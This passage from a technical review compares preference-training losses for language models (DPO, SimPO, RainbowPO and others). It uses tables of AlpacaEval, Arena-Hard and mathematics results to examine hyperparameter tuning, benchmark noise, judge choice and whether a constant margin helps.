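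Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) provide a third set of results in *RainbowPO*, which combines parts of earlier methods into a new loss. They trained the same Llama 3 chat model as the other two papers and built the preference pairs the same way as SimPO v0.2, with the same scoring model.

| Source | Before training (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | SimPO's lead | Lead without length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
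| SimPO paper | 26.0 | 48.2 | 53.7 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| AlphaDPO paper | 24.0 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 3.7 | −1.2 |
| RainbowPO paper, one epoch | 22.9 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| RainbowPO paper, three epochs | 22.9 | 43.7 | 48.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

SimPO leads in every comparison after length correction, so its lead looks reliable for this model, but the size of that lead is much less certain. Two more passes over the data improved DPO by almost 6 points and hardly changed SimPO, halving the difference between them. Without length correction, the lead nearly disappears in three of the four rows, so much of SimPO's advantage here comes from winning about as often with shorter answers.

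### Tuning, noise and judges

A method with more hyperparameters gives researchers more chances to find a high score. The ranges in the SimPO paper allow 12 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO, and 48 combinations of β, γ and learning rate for SimPO. Suppose that every combination were equally good and that scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If researchers tried every combination, the best score would on average be 1.6 points above the true level for DPO and 2.2 points above it for SimPO. The extra hyperparameter alone would add 0.6 points.

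The AlphaDPO paper lists 96 hyperparameter combinations each for SimPO and AlphaDPO, so neither method should have benefited from more runs. But the actual search seems to have gone beyond that list, since AlphaDPO's final values of γ were 0.15, 0.4 and 0.6, while the listed ones are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The values of β listed for SimPO are 2, 4, 6 and 8, which leaves out the 2.5 that Meng and colleagues chose for Mistral-Instruct. Such choices could account for part of the two-point difference.

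AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 questions. The standard error of a length-controlled win rate in the RainbowPO paper is about 0.8 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the errors are independent. A lead of 2.1 points is then just under two standard errors. These standard errors cover only the choice of questions, not the variation from retraining with another random seed.

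The choice of judge can reverse a result. Zhao and colleagues scored each model with GPT-4 and then with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose judgments match human judgments about equally often (68.5% and 67.5%). When they changed DPO's reference term, the length-controlled win rate fell by 1.7 points with GPT-4 as the judge and rose by 2.9 points with Llama 3.

The ranking of methods also depends on the benchmark. The AlphaDPO paper includes Arena-Hard scores adjusted for formatting as well as length. On Llama 3 v0.2, IPO scores highest at 31.1%, just ahead of AlphaDPO at 30.8%, while SimPO is sixth at 28.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, however, IPO is 18 points behind AlphaDPO.

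### RainbowPO's test of the margin

RainbowPO tests the constant margin separately from other changes to DPO. Zhao and colleagues call the margin "home advantage", a term from extensions of the Bradley-Terry model to sport. The analogy is loose, because the home team is known before a match, whereas this loss function gives the advantage to whichever response was rejected.

The best beta for DPO was found first, then margins of different sizes were added while beta was kept at that value. The same was done with length-normalised DPO. The table gives the change in win rate in percentage points.

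| Judge and measure | Margin added to DPO | Margin added to length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, length-controlled | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4, uncorrected | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, uncorrected | −1.6 | +0.8 |
| Average | −0.7 | −0.5 |

Performance fell steadily as the margin added to DPO grew, while length normalisation raised DPO's average by 1.8 points. Meng and colleagues also saw no benefit from adding a constant margin to DPO on two Mistral models.

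However, the test somewhat disadvantages the margin by using the beta that works best for DPO without one. A positive margin moves the policy further at the same beta, so adding one there is likely to overshoot, and a larger beta might have compensated. The results show that adding a margin to a well-tuned DPO run does not help, but they do not show whether DPO with a margin and a beta tuned for it would outperform plain DPO.

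Zhao and colleagues also have a method of their own to promote, and it contains a constant offset. RainbowPO uses SimPO's score and subtracts

α × beta × (reference's average log-probability for y⁺ − that for y⁻) + (1 − α) × γ.

At α = 0 this is SimPO, and at α = 1 it is length-normalised DPO. Unlike AlphaDPO's α, this one moves between the two methods. Zhao and colleagues interpret the constant as part of a better reference policy, one that favours every preferred response by the same amount.

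With α between 0 and 1, the mixture raised the length-controlled win rate of length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5% under GPT-4, and from 61.4% to 61.9% under Llama. This is better evidence for a constant than the test of home advantage, but the mixture also weakens the reference term. A run with the same α and γ = 0 would separate the two changes. The benefit is less clear in the complete method, which also scales each pair by a measure of uncertainty. Removing the mixture from that method lowered the GPT-4 score from 51.7% to 50.5% but raised the Llama score from 63.9% to 64.6%.

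### A comparison with wider tuning

The broadest comparison, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers with no margin method of their own. They tuned eight losses in the same pipeline, fine-tuning base models on the public UltraChat dialogues and then training them on UltraFeedback pairs. They generally searched at least six values of beta and up to four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. A separate set of experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers, so they needed no judge.

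Four of the losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, compare the two responses directly. ORPO scores a response by the log odds of its length-normalised probability and uses neither a reference model nor an offset. The first three columns of results give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama models, and the last two give average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5 models.

| Loss | Llama 3B, best run (%) | Llama 8B, best run (%) | Llama 8B, mean of best three (%) | Maths, 7B (%) | Maths, 14B (%) |
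|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 29.7 | 32.8 |

SimPO scores within a point of DPO on both Llama models, but is 1.3 points behind on mathematics at both sizes. ORPO has the highest single score on the 8-billion-parameter model but the lowest average over its best three runs, so a ranking can depend heavily on one lucky or well-chosen setting.

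The other four losses score each response separately, raising one score and lowering the other regardless of the gap between them. On the 8-billion-parameter model, they averaged about 5 points lower than the four in the table. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that comparing the responses directly matters more than which score the loss uses.

SimPO's advantage may be so small here because DPO was tuned over lower values of beta. DPO's best beta was 0.003 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.005 on Mistral, whereas the searches in the SimPO and AlphaDPO papers went no lower than 0.01. In the most similar setup in the SimPO paper, which also started from a base Llama model and used the same two datasets, SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points, compared with 0.8 points here. The two starting models differ, so tuning may not account for the whole difference. On the 8-billion-parameter model,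 SimPO's search was also smaller than DPO's, with one learning rate and γ/beta fixed at 0.5, so its best score could be higher too.

The comparison does not isolate the margin, because SimPO also normalises length and drops the reference model. But the mathematics runs give some evidence about the margin's size. The best γ/beta was 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. Part of this difference comes from the search, since Gorbatovski and colleagues tried ratios below 0.1 only on the larger model. Even so, a ratio that worked well on one model was far from the best on the other. The best beta was 20 for both, which makes SimPO's loss close to RePO's hard cut-off.

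Across the grid of settings, losses with a reference term were generally less likely to lose quality at a poor setting, but their best results were no better than those of losses without one. DPO and IPO did better than the others when the starting model had seen only 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data. This counts against the suggestion by Meng and colleagues that staying close to a weak reference may not be worthwhile.

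Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested f-DPO with forward KL, which Zeng and colleagues had used as a baseline for TDPO. Even after tuning, it averaged 26.7% on mathematics at 7 billion parameters and 28.4% at 14 billion, about 4 points below DPO. Poor settings alone therefore probably don't explain its weak accuracy in the TDPO paper.

Unlike most chat-model comparisons, this one measures KL on text that the trained models generate and plots win rate against that KL for different values of beta. On the smaller Llama model, the methods' confidence intervals overlap and no loss is clearly better at a given KL. Researchers could use the same procedure to test an offset on a chat model by keeping the score fixed, training with and without the offset, and retuning beta and the learning rate equally for both.

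### Offsets in released models

Meng and colleagues report that training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model with SimPO moved it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, as of September 2024. This made it the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters at the time. Using people's votes avoids the problems of a model judge, but the comparison is with the original Gemma model, so the gain can be attributed only to the whole training procedure, not to the margin in particular.

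Meta dropped the margin from its Llama 3 reward model in 2024, and that decision is weak evidence about whether the preference losses developers use for newer models should include an offset.
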